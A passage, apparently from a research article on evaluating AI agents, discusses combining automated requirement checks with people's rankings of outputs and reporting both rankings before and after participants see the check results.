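Different requirements need different checks. *EverydayBench* uses programs to test things like arithmetic and file structure, compares factual claims with the pages an agent cites, and uses a scoring guide for matters of judgment. Asking participants to check a list of requirements themselves may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't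 meaningfully improve their accuracy.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of measurement complement each other. Zhong and colleagues compared automatic scores with people's votes on coding answers from the website Arena. A score that combined whether the code worked with how well it followed instructions matched voters' ranking of the models more closely than either part alone.

After the checks, participants could see the results and rank the outputs again. If P1 hadn't noticed the wrong address in A's invitation and now moves it to third place, the original ranking missed that failure. If P1 knows about the wrong address and still puts A first, P1 may think the error is easy to correct. An invitation that meets every requirement but comes last probably lacks something P1 wanted but didn't write down, and the researcher can ask what it was.

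The second ranking shouldn't replace the first, because seeing a list of failures may make people give those failures too much weight. Reporting both would show how much the checks changed the rankings.

A study could then report, for example, that system A came first for 14 of 20 requests and met every essential requirement for six of the 20. If it had met them for 19, its ranks might have been the same, but it would be far more useful.
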